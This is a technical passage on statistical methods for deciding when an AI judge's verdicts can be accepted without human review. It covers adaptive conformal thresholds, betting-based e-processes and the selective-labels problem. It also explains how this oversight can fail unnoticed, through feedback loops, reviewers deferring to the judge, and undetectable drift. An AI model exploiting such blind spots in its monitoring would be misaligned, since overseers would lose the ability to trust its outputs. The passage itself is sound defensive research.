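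The rule can also stall earlier. If the judge never reports a confidence above 0.97, the rule stalls as soon as the threshold exceeds 0.97.

Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, show how to keep such a rule moving. In their problem a system repeatedly selects a subset of options, such as drivers to contact for a ride request, and learns only whether the subset contained a success. The share of successes has to track a target $\phi$ at low cost. A control variable rises after failures and falls after successes. When it reaches an upper limit $\Lambda$, the system must take an action that is certain to succeed, such as contacting every driver, and when it reaches 0, one that is certain to fail. The update always runs as usual, and only the action is forced. For every sequence of inputs and every window of $L$ consecutive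 rounds after a short start-up phase, they prove that

$$\Big|\frac1L\sum_{t\in\text{window}}Y_t-\phi\Big|\le\frac{\Lambda+2\eta}{\eta L},$$

where $Y_t$ is 1 for a success and $\eta$ is the step size. If the inputs are independent draws from one source, the method is also economical. With $n$ selection rules to choose from, its total cost over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best policy by an amount of order $\sqrt{nT\log(nT)}$.

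They compare this with the usual practice of capping the control variable. In one test, an image classifier returned its top 0, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 labels, and the target was to include the correct label 80% of the time. At first the correct label was always among the top five. Then they switched to images on which it ranked 80th or lower, so only the full list of 100 would include it. The method with forced actions soon returned to the target, while the capped version kept choosing short lists for much longer.

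For a judge, escalation is the action that cannot fail. To repair the stalled rule, the operator sets a boundary at or below 1. Whenever the threshold is above this boundary, the system must escalate the item, and the operator records a success, which lowers the threshold by $\gamma\alpha$. The boundary should be low enough that items with confidence at or above it keep arriving.

The repair changes what the bound covers. If $F_T$ is the number of forced escalations, telescoping now gives

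$$\text{wrong accepted verdicts}\le\alpha(N_T+F_T)+\frac{1+\gamma(1-\alpha)-\lambda_1}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $N_T$ shows that selective risk can approach $\alpha(1+F_T/N_T)$ instead of $\alpha$. With 8,000 accepted verdicts and 400 forced escalations, the limit rises from 10% to 10.5%, plus the term for the start. But if every verdict is wrong, the system eventually accepts one item in ten and is forced to escalate the other nine, so selective risk is 100% even though the bound holds. The judge that accepts every tenth item has the same loophole. The theorem of Gollapudi and colleagues also counts successes over all rounds, so it does not control selective risk. An operator can at least monitor $F_T/N_T$ without labels.

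*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) takes a different approach and targets selective risk directly. It draws the threshold for each question at random from a grid of 1,000 values, and shifts probability towards values that have produced few errors and few abstentions. It needs feedback only on accepted answers. If an answer with a confidence of 0.9 turns out to be wrong, every threshold up to 0.9 would also have accepted it, so the feedback on that answer updates the probabilities of all those thresholds.

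With probability at least $1-\delta$, selective risk exceeds $\alpha$ by at most a term of order $1/\sqrt T$ divided by the automation rate. For 60,000 questions and $\delta=0.05$, the formula allows an excess of about 5 percentage points if the system answers everything and about 10 if it answers half. The bound becomes useless as abstention nears 100%. In one 60,000-question experiment with a 10% target, four fifths of the questions came from the harder of two datasets, and GPT-5.4 ended at a selective risk of 13.8%. The feedback in these tests came from another language model, which agreed with human annotations about 92% of the time.

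### Choosing the step size

A larger $\gamma$ makes the threshold react faster and tightens the long-run bound, but also makes the threshold swing more when nothing has changed. The table assumes a 10% limit and a starting threshold of 0.80. The swing figures also assume independent items and a stable stream on which raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers overall risk by one percentage point.

| Step size | Largest excess over 10% after 10,000 items | Standard deviation of overall risk on a stable stream | Errors in a row until full escalation |
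|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 points | 0.7 points | 223 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 points | 2.1 points | 23 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 points | about 7 points | 3 |

The long-run bound alone would favour the largest step, with which the risk on a given item could easily be 3% or 17%.

Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma=0.005$ because it gave fairly stable levels that still followed the observed shifts. They predicted the volatility of 12 stocks with a 90% coverage target and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. The adaptive method performed well on all 12, while a version with a fixed level clearly failed on several, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

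They also derive a best step size for an environment that switches between hidden states. It is proportional to the square root of the average change in the ideal level from one item to the next, and an average change of 0.00005 gives $\gamma=0.01$. Even with this step size and a perfectly estimated score distribution, their theorem only limits the root-mean-square gap between actual and target risk to about 10 percentage points. With a 10% target, the theorem is therefore more useful for choosing $\gamma$ than for guaranteeing the risk. An operator would also have to know the amount of drift beforehand, which *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) calls an unrealistic assumption.

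Several methods avoid choosing a single step size by running copies of the rule with different step sizes in parallel and combining their thresholds. One of them, DtACI, has a guarantee on regret, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best alternative in hindsight. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) describes that alternative as the best fixed step size. DtACI gives control over shorter stretches in exchange for some bias in the long-run error rate. A judge that runs such copies needs the labels of escalated items, since a copy with a looser threshold might have accepted those items.

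Strongly adaptive methods bound regret over every interval of time, so low regret in the first year can't make up for high regret in a later month. But the loss measures how far the threshold is from the right quantile of the scores, and Gui and colleagues point out that low regret on this loss does not by itself imply the right error rate. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) shows that the average error rate does converge to the target if a related kind of regret, computed from the slopes of the loss, grows slowly enough and the scores don't grow too fast.

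### Decaying steps and a cheaper override

A decaying schedule starts with large steps and shrinks them, for example $\gamma_t=t^{-(1-\beta)}$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Gui and colleagues restate a bound for this schedule. If the threshold is on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error rate over $T$ items is within $2T^{-\beta}$ of the target. With $\beta=0.5$ and 10,000 items, the gap is at most 2 percentage points. If $\beta$ is below 0.5 and the stream is stable, the threshold also converges to the correct value, which it never does with a constant step.

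Smaller steps make the threshold react more slowly. With $\beta=0.5$, the step falls to 0.001 by the millionth item, and a judge that suddenly fails can then make over 200 errors before the threshold rises from 0.80 to 1. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) compares constant and decaying steps for labelling cell types online with expert checks. It keeps constant steps as the default and treats decaying steps as a more stable variant that is not better in every case.

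Gui and colleagues show that a method can do better than decaying steps even on a stable stream. They count how often a method disagrees with an ideal rule that knows the true distribution about whether an item is an error. For $\beta=0.5$, this count grows like $T^{3/4}$ with decaying steps. Their own method, conformal calibration with an override, achieves $T^{1/2}$ under the same long-run constraint. In simulations of 250,000 items, the override also disagreed with the ideal rule less often than decaying steps did at all three values of $\beta$ they compared.

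To apply the override to a judge, the operator checks before each item whether one more accepted error would take the total above $\alpha t$ plus a fixed allowance. If it would, the system escalates the item. With a 10% limit and an allowance of one error, the judge can accept at most 1,001 errors in any stream of 10,000 items.

A limit this tight would require many forced decisions if it had to hold in both directions, but an operator has no reason to force errors when there are too few. According to Gui and colleagues' extension to separate upper and lower limits, the number of forced decisions stays at order $\sqrt T$ if only one limit is tight. On a stable stream with a true overall risk of exactly 10%, that is roughly 240 forced escalations in 10,000 items. When every verdict gets checked, a one-sided override seems a better choice for a judge than a constantly moving threshold, at least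 while the stream is stable. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine such an override with calibration that follows drift.

### Bursts, swings and the present moment

A long period with few errors can lower the threshold so far that the system later accepts many errors before it recovers. Suppose that a judge with an overall risk of 5% runs for 10,000 items with $\gamma=0.01$, a 10% limit and no lower bound on the threshold. The threshold drops from 0.80 to about −4.2. If the judge then starts to give only wrong verdicts with high confidence, the system accepts nearly 580 of them before the threshold passes 1. Resetting negative thresholds to 0 cuts this to 112. It also limits errors in every window of $L$ items to $0.1L+100.9$. In a day with 1,000 items, that allows up to 200 errors, twice the target.

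The threshold can also swing forever without settling on a good value. For example, a judge might report a confidence of 0.90 on every item and be wrong half the time. The system accepts whenever the threshold is at or below 0.90, and after an error it usually escalates several items until the threshold has come down again. The risk averages 10% over time, as the bound requires, but at any given moment it is 50% if the threshold is at or below 0.90 and 0% if it is higher.

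*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) also argues, in general terms, that adaptive conformal inference controls the realised error rate, not the true one, even when every item has a label.

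## E-values and confidence sequences: guarantees that survive repeated looks

Adaptive conformal inference keeps the count of past errors near a target, but the operator can't use it to tell whether today's threshold is safe. That requires a test of the threshold's true risk that stays valid however often the operator checks it. Such tests work like a series of bets, and in their basic form they need a human label for every item the tested threshold would accept.

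### Repeated looks at an exact bound

Suppose a threshold's true selective risk is just above the 10% limit, so the operator should not use it. The operator collects labels on verdicts the threshold would accept. After each label, they recompute the exact 95% upper bound used in the one-time calibration, and they adopt the threshold the first time the bound is 10% or lower.

The operator can first adopt the unsafe threshold at the 29th label, if there have been no errors, which happens with probability 4.7%. With one error they can first adopt it at the 46th label, with two at the 61st, and with three at the 76th. The chance that they have adopted it by those labels is 7.2%, 9.0% and 10.3% respectively, and it keeps growing as long as they keep looking.

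### Betting against an unsafe threshold

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes testing as a game. A statistician starts with one unit of money and bets on each new observation at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If the statistician makes a lot of money, the hypothesis is probably false.

For a judge, the hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that each accepted verdict has at least a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong, given the past. Before seeing a label, the operator picks a bet $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/(1-\alpha)$. The label then multiplies the money by

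$$1-\lambda(w-\alpha),$$

where $w$ is 1 if the human disagrees with the verdict and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, a correct verdict multiplies the money by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. Items that the threshold would escalate leave the money unchanged.

If the threshold is unsafe, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, so the money cannot grow on average. This makes the money a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its current value. The money at a time fixed in advance is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A series is an e-process if its value is an e-value whenever the operator stops, even if they choose when to stop by watching the series. Every non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an e-process.

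Ville's inequality turns this into an error probability. If $M_t$ is the money after $t$ labels and the hypothesis is true, then

$$P(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } M_t\ge 1/\delta)\le\delta .$$

To see why, suppose the operator stops betting as soon as the money reaches $1/\delta$ and keeps what they have. Stopping early cannot make an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected money at any time $T$ is still at most 1. If the money reaches $1/\delta$ by time $T$ with probability $p$, the expected money at $T$ is at least $p/\delta$, so $p$ is at most $\delta$. Since this holds for every $T$, it also holds with no time limit.

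An operator who adopts a threshold once the money reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% probability of adopting an unsafe one, even if they look after every label. The guarantee also holds if they change the bet from item to item, pause the labelling, or collect more labels after an inconclusive result. The items need not be exchangeable or independent, but the operator must set each bet before seeing the item's label, since otherwise they could bet only on correct verdicts. The test rejects only the claim that the threshold was unsafe on every item so far, so a threshold that passes may still be unsafe now if the risk has drifted.

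### The size of the bet

In the running example, the judge is wrong on 4% of the high band, and the limit is 10%. In a typical run of 25 labeled verdicts from this band, 24 are correct and one is wrong.

| Bet $\lambda$ | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Typical run of 25 | Labels to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.05 | × 0.55 | × 1.77 | about 131 |
| 2/3 | × 1.067 | × 0.40 | × 1.88 | about 118 |
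| 1 | × 1.10 | × 0.10 | × 0.985 | no growth |

The largest of these bets gains the most from each correct verdict, but one error cancels all the gains from the other 24 verdicts. At the maximum, $\lambda=1/0.9$, the money reaches 20 after 29 correct verdicts in a row, the same number the exact bound requires, but a single error reduces it to zero permanently.

For a true risk $r$, the bet with the fastest growth is

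$$\lambda^*=\frac{\alpha-r}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} .$$

This gives 2/3 for the high band. For the high and middle bands together, where the risk is 7%, it gives 1/3, and reaching 20 takes about 542 labels. A one-time exact test with the same observed rate would pass at about 300 labels, so part of the difference comes from letting the operator check the result at any time. In return, the operator can continue an unfinished test. The 400 accepted items in the original calibration set would bring the money to about 9, and new labels could continue from there.

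These figures are first-order estimates, calculated by dividing $\log 20$ by the average growth of the logarithm per label. They cover a single threshold and assume that the operator already knows the best bet. The number of labels needed also varies a lot between streams, with a standard deviation of roughly 80 labels for the high band and 420 for the two bands together.

An operator who doesn't know the true risk can split the initial money between several bets and add up the results, since the total is still an e-process. If half goes on $\lambda=1/3$ and half on $\lambda=2/3$, the total reaches 20 by the time the better half has grown by a factor of 40. That takes about 146 labels for the high band and 667 for both bands, so not knowing the right bet requires only modestly more labels here.

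### Confidence sequences

The same game can also produce an interval for the error rate. The operator plays one game for every possible rate $m$ between 0 and 1, with odds that would be fair if $m$ were the true rate, and may now bet in either direction. After $t$ labels, the set $C_t$ contains every $m$ whose game has not yet reached $1/\delta$. Statisticians call this inverting a family of tests. The true rate $r$ can drop out only if its own game reaches $1/\delta$, and since that game is fair, Ville's inequality gives

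$$P(r\in C_t\text{ for all }t)\ge 1-\delta .$$

A series of sets with this property is called a confidence sequence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas note that this property is equivalent to having the same coverage whenever someone decides to stop. They also cite a proof that this construction can match or improve on any other confidence sequence. The rate must stay constant, but the items need not be independent.

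One simple strategy estimates the error rate after $n$ labels and $k$ disagreements as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, and in each game places the bet that would be best if this estimate were right. With 28 disagreements in 400 labels, the resulting 95% confidence sequence runs from about 3.3% to 12.5%. With 140 in 2,000, it runs from 5.0% to 9.4%. An exact one-time interval for the 400 labels is narrower, from about 4.7% to 10.0%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard one-time formula that ignores the low variance of rare errors, gives 0.2% to 13.8%, which is wider than even the confidence sequence.

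When the rate is a steady 7%, this strategy needs about 1,270 labels to exclude a rate of 10%, more than twice the 542 that the best bet needs. It needs more because it has to learn the rate and also bets on the possibility that the rate is higher. The one-sided test is therefore the better choice for an operator who only wants to know whether a threshold is safe.

### A margin for every sample size

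A test or confidence sequence covers one threshold, but an operator chooses among many. Hultberg and colleagues account for this choice, for overall risk, with a safety margin $\gamma_n$. After $n$ labels, their rule picks the loosest threshold whose observed risk is at most $\alpha-\gamma_n$.

At some threshold, the true overall risk is exactly $\alpha$. Any looser threshold accepts the same errors and perhaps more, so its observed risk is at least as high. As long as the observed risk at this threshold stays above $\alpha-\gamma_n$, the rule cannot pick it or any looser one, so the rule's choice is safe. The operator doesn't know this threshold, but it is fixed, so a single bound on how far its observed risk can fall below $\alpha$ covers the choice among all thresholds.

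This bound has to hold at every sample size, and it comes from Ville's inequality. Let $S_n$ be the amount by which the number of accepted errors at this threshold falls short of $\alpha n$. For limits up to 50% and any fixed $\tau>0$, the quantity

$$\exp\!\big(\tau S_n-\tfrac12\tau^2\alpha(1-\alpha)n\big)$$

never exceeds a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or below. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $S_n$ therefore stays below the straight line $\log(1/\delta)/\tau+\tfrac12\tau\alpha(1-\alpha)n$ at all times. A straight line is tight only near one sample size, so they use a technique called stitching. They divide the sample sizes into stretches, each twice as long as the one before, choose a different $\tau$ for each, and give each a share of $\delta$. The result is

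$$\gamma_n=1.44\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)h_n}{n}},\qquad h_n=2\log\!\Big(1+\log_2\frac{n}{m}\Big)+\log\frac{\pi^2}{6\delta},$$

where $m$ is the first sample size at which the margin is no larger than $\alpha$. For $\alpha=10\%$ and $\delta=0.05$, $m$ is 66, and until then the system escalates everything.

In the running example, the high and middle bands have an overall risk of 5.6%. At that observed rate, the rule accepts them once there are about 615 labels. A betting test of overall risk with the best possible bet would need about 238 labels on average. The operator can compute the margin in advance and without a betting strategy, but it is fairly loose at these sample sizes.

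Hultberg and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the true risk also stays above a lower limit that rises towards $\alpha$ as labels accumulate. For the same settings, their formula puts overall risk between about 7.2% and 10% after 8,192 labels. This lower limit requires a confidence score with few ties. A judge that reported only three levels of confidence, one for each band, would stay at 5.6% however many labels arrived, because the next setting has an overall risk of 12.6%, above the 10% limit.

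The method requires an unchanging source and a label for every item. The argument doesn't apply to selective risk, because selective risk can fall as the threshold loosens.

### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo apply the betting test to selective risk. Their method, Conformal Selective Acting, is for a language model that keeps training after deployment while an automatic verifier marks each answer right or wrong. The verifier could be, for example, a program that checks the answer to a maths problem.

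The operator fixes a grid of thresholds, 15 in most of the experiments, and starts one e-process for each. When the model answers a question, the system releases the answer if its confidence passes the current threshold and withholds it otherwise. The verifier checks the answer either way. The system then updates the e-process of every threshold that would have released this answer. A threshold is certified once its e-process reaches $2m/\delta$, where $m$ is now the number of thresholds, and the system deploys the loosest certified one. If none is certified, it releases nothing.

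With 15 thresholds and $\delta=0.05$, the e-value has to reach 600 instead of 20, which takes slightly more than twice as many labels. An operator who tested the thresholds in order from the strictest, as in fixed sequence testing, could keep the requirement at 20 as long as the safe thresholds stay the same.

The choice of bet can add far more to the number of labels needed. Khosravi and Huo use past labels to compute the gap between $\alpha$ and the observed error rate, divide it by $(1-\alpha)^2$, and cap the result. Dividing by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ instead gives the fastest growth, so at a 10% limit their bet is a ninth of the best one. The following first-order figures count labels on items that the threshold would accept.

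| Test | High band | High and middle bands |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, best bet | 118 | 542 |
| 15 thresholds, best bet | 253 | 1,157 |
| 15 thresholds, bet of Khosravi and Huo | about 1,480 | about 6,000 |

They tested the bet in a simulation with a 30% limit, where it is over 40% as large as the best bet and its weakness has little effect. It certified thresholds after 337 rounds on average, close to the 317 of the best fixed bet they tried, while a fixed bet of 0.01 certified nothing in 3,000 rounds. They also prove that the certification time grows at the optimal rate as the gap between risk and limit shrinks, but this result ignores constant factors. Any predictable bet in the permitted range keeps the e-processes valid, so an operator with a strict limit should use a larger one.

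### The bound and its assumptions

Written out in full, their bound on the realised error rate, which holds for all $T$ at once with probability at least $1-2\delta$, is

$$\hat r_T\le\alpha+\bar\nu_T+c_1\sqrt{\frac{L_T}{N_T}}+c_2\frac{L_T}{N_T},\qquad L_T=\log\frac1\delta+\log\log(eN_T+e).$$

Here $N_T$ counts released answers, $\bar\nu_T$ is an average of the drift budgets the operator declares, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the unstated constants. The proof has two parts, each with a failure probability of $\delta$. The first applies Ville's inequality to each e-process up to the moment its threshold becomes safe, which shows that the system certifies no threshold too early. The second uses another supermartingale to limit how far chance can push the realised rate above the risk of safe thresholds.

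The theorem needs the following assumptions.

- **Predictability:** the model and the confidence score for a round depend only on earlier rounds. Training between rounds is allowed.
- **Monotone risk:** at any given time, the error rate among released answers does not fall as the threshold loosens.
- **Stability:** within each period between restarts of the e-processes, the loosest safe threshold never becomes stricter, so a threshold that is safe stays safe until the next restart.
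- **Drift budgets:** the declared budgets are at least as large as the actual drift on rounds with a safe threshold.

Khosravi and Huo obtain monotone risk by fitting a non-decreasing curve to the confidence scores on held-out data before deployment. This makes the *estimated* error rate monotone but cannot ensure that the true rate is, especially after further training of the model.

Stability is the most demanding assumption. The drift budgets don't relax it, because the theorem requires both. If a certified threshold becomes unsafe before the next restart, the theorem doesn't apply, however large the declared budget. If the first part of the proof succeeds, every deployed threshold is safe whenever it is in use, and the bound would hold without the drift term. Restarting the tests more often shortens the period over which stability has to hold, but each restart revokes all certifications,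 and regaining them takes 100 to 400 rounds by the paper's estimate.

### The experiments

The main experiment used eight question benchmarks from fields such as medicine, law and finance, with risk limits from 5% to 30%. None of the 480 simulated streams exceeded its limit under the paper's way of counting. At one selected limit per benchmark, between 5% and 25%, the method released 28.9% to 71.7% of answers, with selective risks between 2.6% and 20.3%. Conformal risk control released no answers on six of the eight benchmarks at these limits. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the limit on every stream, but it is not designed to control selective risk.

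The results are weaker at strict limits. At 5%, the limit in the hospital contract that motivates the paper, the method released answers on only one of the eight benchmarks. The streams also supplied unusually many labels, because each consisted of 30 shuffled passes over one set of 565 to 2,880 questions. Having many more labels than distinct questions helps a bet that accumulates evidence slowly.

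In a second experiment, the models actually trained during the test, with a small weight update between batches of questions. Five model-benchmark pairs produced 10,300 answers. Across 100 runs with limits from 15% to 40%, Khosravi and Huo report no violations and release rates from 52.0% to 90.9%. The highest rate came from a medical benchmark with a 30% limit, where releasing every answer would have given an error rate of only 28.5%. To lengthen the streams, they again shuffled the recorded answers, which mixed answers from early and late versions of the model and removed much of the drift that the experiment was supposed to include.

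They tested changing streams more directly in 16 settings, which combined unfavourable question orders, such as easy questions before hard ones, with different limits. The method had no violations in 160 streams, while adaptive conformal inference had violations in 15 of the 16 settings. But the method released nothing in nine settings. Eight of these are probably medical streams with limits of 5% and 10%, at which it had also released nothing in the main experiment. The test therefore gives good evidence that the method is cautious, but little evidence about whether it can stay useful while a stream changes.

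A smaller test on 200 maths problems did produce a violation, in one of 20 runs with every answer checked. The theorem allows for this because its guarantee has a failure probability.

### A verifier on every round

All these results depend on the verifier checking every answer, including those the system withholds. Exact-match checking takes about 59 microseconds per answer, compared with 17 seconds to generate it. The labels may arrive late, because the system can queue the answers and update the e-processes once they are labelled. Khosravi and Huo point out that if the verifier checked only released answers, the guarantee would still hold, but the system could never certify a looser threshold than the one in use.

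With an AI judge, the human takes the place of the verifier and labels only the escalated items, so the e-processes for the current threshold and all stricter ones receive no new evidence. The e-process for a looser threshold receives labels only for the extra items that threshold would accept, and the judge is less sure about those than about the items already accepted.

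## What goes wrong when only escalated verdicts are labelled

When humans label only escalated items, the threshold determines which items get labels, and those labels are then used to update the threshold. This feedback can push the threshold far from its best setting even if the judge, the items and the human labels never change.

### Labels missing by design

The operator wants to know the selective risk, $P(w_t=1\mid a_t=1)$, where $w_t=1$ marks a disagreement and $a_t=1$ an accepted verdict. But the labels come only from escalated items, so they estimate $P(w_t=1\mid a_t=0)$, the disagreement rate among those items. If the system in the running example accepts the high and middle bands, the selective risk is 7% and the disagreement rate among escalated items is 35%.

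Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same gap at a microlending company, which had repayment records for approved loans but none for rejected applications.

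Statisticians can often correct for missing labels by giving extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to recover the missing quantities exactly. Whether a label is missing can depend only on recorded information, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labelled. An escalation threshold satisfies the first assumption better than a court does, because it uses only the recorded confidence. But it violates the second, known as overlap or positivity, because the chance of a label is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. Inverse-propensity weighting divides by this chance, so it would have to divide by zero for verdicts above the threshold.

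In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that a model can only extrapolate to the unlabelled cases. They tested this on partly simulated data from a child-maltreatment hotline, where an outcome is known only if staff investigate the call. A model trained on investigated calls generalised badly to calls that staff confidently dismissed, and evaluating it only on investigated calls did not reveal the problem. Their remedy is to assume that staff are right wherever they consistently make the same decision. For an AI judge, this would mean assuming that confident verdicts are correct, but the operator is trying to find out whether they are.

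Older work on one-sided feedback in online learning addresses the same difficulty. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) considers a learner that finds out the right answer only when it accepts an item, just as one learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it. The learner therefore discovers its wrong acceptances but not its wrong rejections. With an AI judge, the feedback is reversed. The human's agreement reveals an unnecessary escalation, but nothing reveals a wrong verdict that the system accepts. The hidden mistakes are the ones the guarantee is supposed to limit, which makes the judge's position worse than a lender's.

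*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies this reversed case, in which a label arrives only if the learner abstains. It compares the learner with the best rule in a fixed list that makes no mistakes on the stream. To keep its mistakes over $T$ items to order $T^{\mu}$, the learner must in general make about $T^{1-\mu}$ more abstentions than that rule, even on a stable stream. With a million items, 1,000 mistakes would mean roughly 1,000 extra escalations, ignoring constants. The result shows that learning about accepted items requires extra escalations, but the comparison is of limited use for a judge that errs in every band, because the only rule without mistakes may be to escalate everything.

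### Two feedback loops

Suppose the system accepts the high and middle bands and the limit on selective risk is 10%. The disagreement rate in the daily labels is 35%, and the operator mistakes it for the judge's error rate. They tighten the threshold until the system accepts only the high band, and then tighten it again.

| Verdicts accepted | Labels a day | Disagreements | Operator's reading | True selective risk |
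|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and middle bands | 200 | 70 | 35% | 7% |
| High band only | 500 | 106 | 21.2% | 4% |
| None | 1,000 | 126 | 12.6% | – |

The reading falls at each step only because easier items join the escalated ones, but the operator may well believe that tightening helps. The last reading is still above 10%, so automation ends, although the system could safely have decided 80% of items.

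With a limit of 15%, the operator would keep loosening and tightening the threshold, even though accepting every verdict would have met the limit. At full escalation the reading is 12.6%, which is low enough for the operator to loosen the threshold and accept the high band. The next reading is 21.2%, so the operator tightens it again.

Retraining a model on selective labels can have a similar effect. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that can be translated into lending. Every applicant would repay, but 90% are of type A and 10% of type B, and the model can only favour type B or treat both alike. Training on all the labels leads to equal treatment. But if the lender starts with even a slight preference for type B, it approves only type B and sees that they all repay. Retraining on those labels then makes the preference as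 strong as the model allows, and type A never gets a loan. The resulting model can be as far from the right one as the range of permitted models allows, even though the population never changes.

The opposite loop arises if the operator uses adaptive conformal inference and counts unlabelled verdicts as correct, because the threshold then falls after every item. With a step size of 0.01, a threshold that starts at 0.75, the lower edge of the middle band, reaches 0.50 after 250 items, or a quarter of a day. A judge that picks the likelier of two answers is always at least 0.50 confident, so the system then accepts every verdict. Selective risk rises from 7% to 12.6%, the recorded error rate is zero, and no more labels arrive. Skipping the update on unlabelled items only slows the fall, because each escalated item still lowers the threshold.

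In both loops, the operator guesses the missing labels. If they assume that accepted verdicts are wrong as often as escalated ones, they waste human work but end up with a label on every item, so they could still compute the disagreement rate in each band and notice the mistake. If they assume that accepted verdicts are all correct, they end up with no labels at all, and nothing in the later data could reveal the mistake.

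### Loosening only where labels exist

The operator can avoid both loops on a stable stream by escalating every item at first. Every item then gets a label, so the operator can test each band before the system accepts any of its verdicts. After the first day of the running example, the operator has 800 labels from the high and middle bands, with 56 disagreements. The exact upper bound on selective risk is about 8.7% at $\delta=0.05$, and the system can start accepting both bands. With a betting test instead, the operator needs about 680 items on average at the best bet.

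From then on, the accepted bands produce no labels. If nothing changes, though, their selective risk stays the same, so the operator's original bound still applies. The guarantee fails only if that bound was wrong from the start, which has a probability of at most 5% no matter how much time passes. The operator therefore has an anytime-valid guarantee on selective risk without ever checking an accepted verdict.

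Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, loosen a threshold in the same direction. They use a low-compute and a high-compute reasoning model, and they see the low-compute model's loss on a query only if the high-compute model also runs. They start by sending every query to the high-compute model, and loosen the threshold once a betting test has accumulated enough evidence. They also keep sending the high-compute model a random share of the remaining queries.

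Without such random checks, the evidence on accepted bands stays valid but never improves. Suppose the operator later wants to accept the more confident part of the low band too, and that errors are spread evenly across that band. If the selective risk of the accepted bands were known to be 7%, the system could accept 96 more items a day within the 10% limit. With a bound of 8.7%, it can accept only about 40 more, even after years of labels from the low band.

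An operator can therefore automate too early. With the best bet, the high band alone passes its test after about 118 labels. If the system starts accepting that band then, the operator has to justify the middle band with stored labels from the high band and new ones from the middle band. Because the middle band is acceptable only in combination with the high band, the operator must show that the high band's disagreement rate is below 8.8%. But 118 labels with five disagreements give an upper bound of about 9.6%, if half of the 5% failure probability is reserved for the middle band. New labels from the middle band cannot lower that bound, so the operator should keep escalating everything until the loosest threshold they hope to use has passed.

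### The premises

The argument for certifying a band once and then accepting it for good holds only if, among other things, the initial labels represent the stream the system will face. Full escalation ensures this for the days it lasts, but a pilot with one cooperative customer would not.

As in one-time calibration, the operator must fix the candidate thresholds and the test in advance. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) makes the same point about a closely related problem. Labels cannot certify a rule that someone redesigned in response to them, even if that person learned only that an earlier version had failed a test.

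Human labels must not depend on the judge's verdict. If reviewers see the verdict first and go along with it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, the measured disagreement rate for all three bands falls from 12.6% to 6.3%. All three bands would then pass, so the system would accept everything and receive no more labels. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a first reviewer labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's output, and only a second reviewer, who settles disagreements, sees both labels and the judge's reasoning.

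The judge must keep giving the same verdict with the same confidence on the same item. An update to the underlying model can change either, even if the items stay the same.

The last premise is that the mix of items and the disagreement rate within each band stay the same. Suppose the mix of accepted items shifts from five high-band items for every three middle-band items to one for every three. Selective risk then reaches 10%, even though the disagreement rate within each band hasn't changed. The operator can detect this shift without labels, because the system records the confidence of every item. A change in the disagreement rate within an accepted band is much harder to notice.

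### A change in the middle band

Suppose reviewers start to prefer shorter answers, and this mainly affects questions where the judge's reported confidence is middling. The disagreement rate in the middle band rises from 12% to 30%, and the rates in the other two bands stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong accepted verdicts a day, high band | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong accepted verdicts a day, middle band | 36 | 90 |
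| Selective risk | 7% | 13.75% |
| Automation rate | 80% | 80% |
| Disagreement among escalated items | 35% | 35% |

The system now accepts 110 wrong verdicts a day instead of 56, and selective risk is well over the limit. It would have stayed within the limit if the middle band's error rate had risen only to 20%. Yet the operator still sees 200 escalated items a day with 70 disagreements, and the items and confidence scores look the same as before.

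### Why no method can detect it

Two copies of the system could have the same items, verdicts, confidence scores and escalated labels, even though the middle band stays at 12% in one and rises to 30% in the other. The labels from the initial period of full escalation would also be the same, because they date from before the change. The operator's data would therefore have the same distribution in both copies.

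A detection method can use only these data and any random numbers it generates, so it raises an alarm with the same probability in both copies. If its false-alarm probability is at most 5% on the stable copy, its probability of detecting the change is also at most 5%, regardless of the algorithm or the amount of data.

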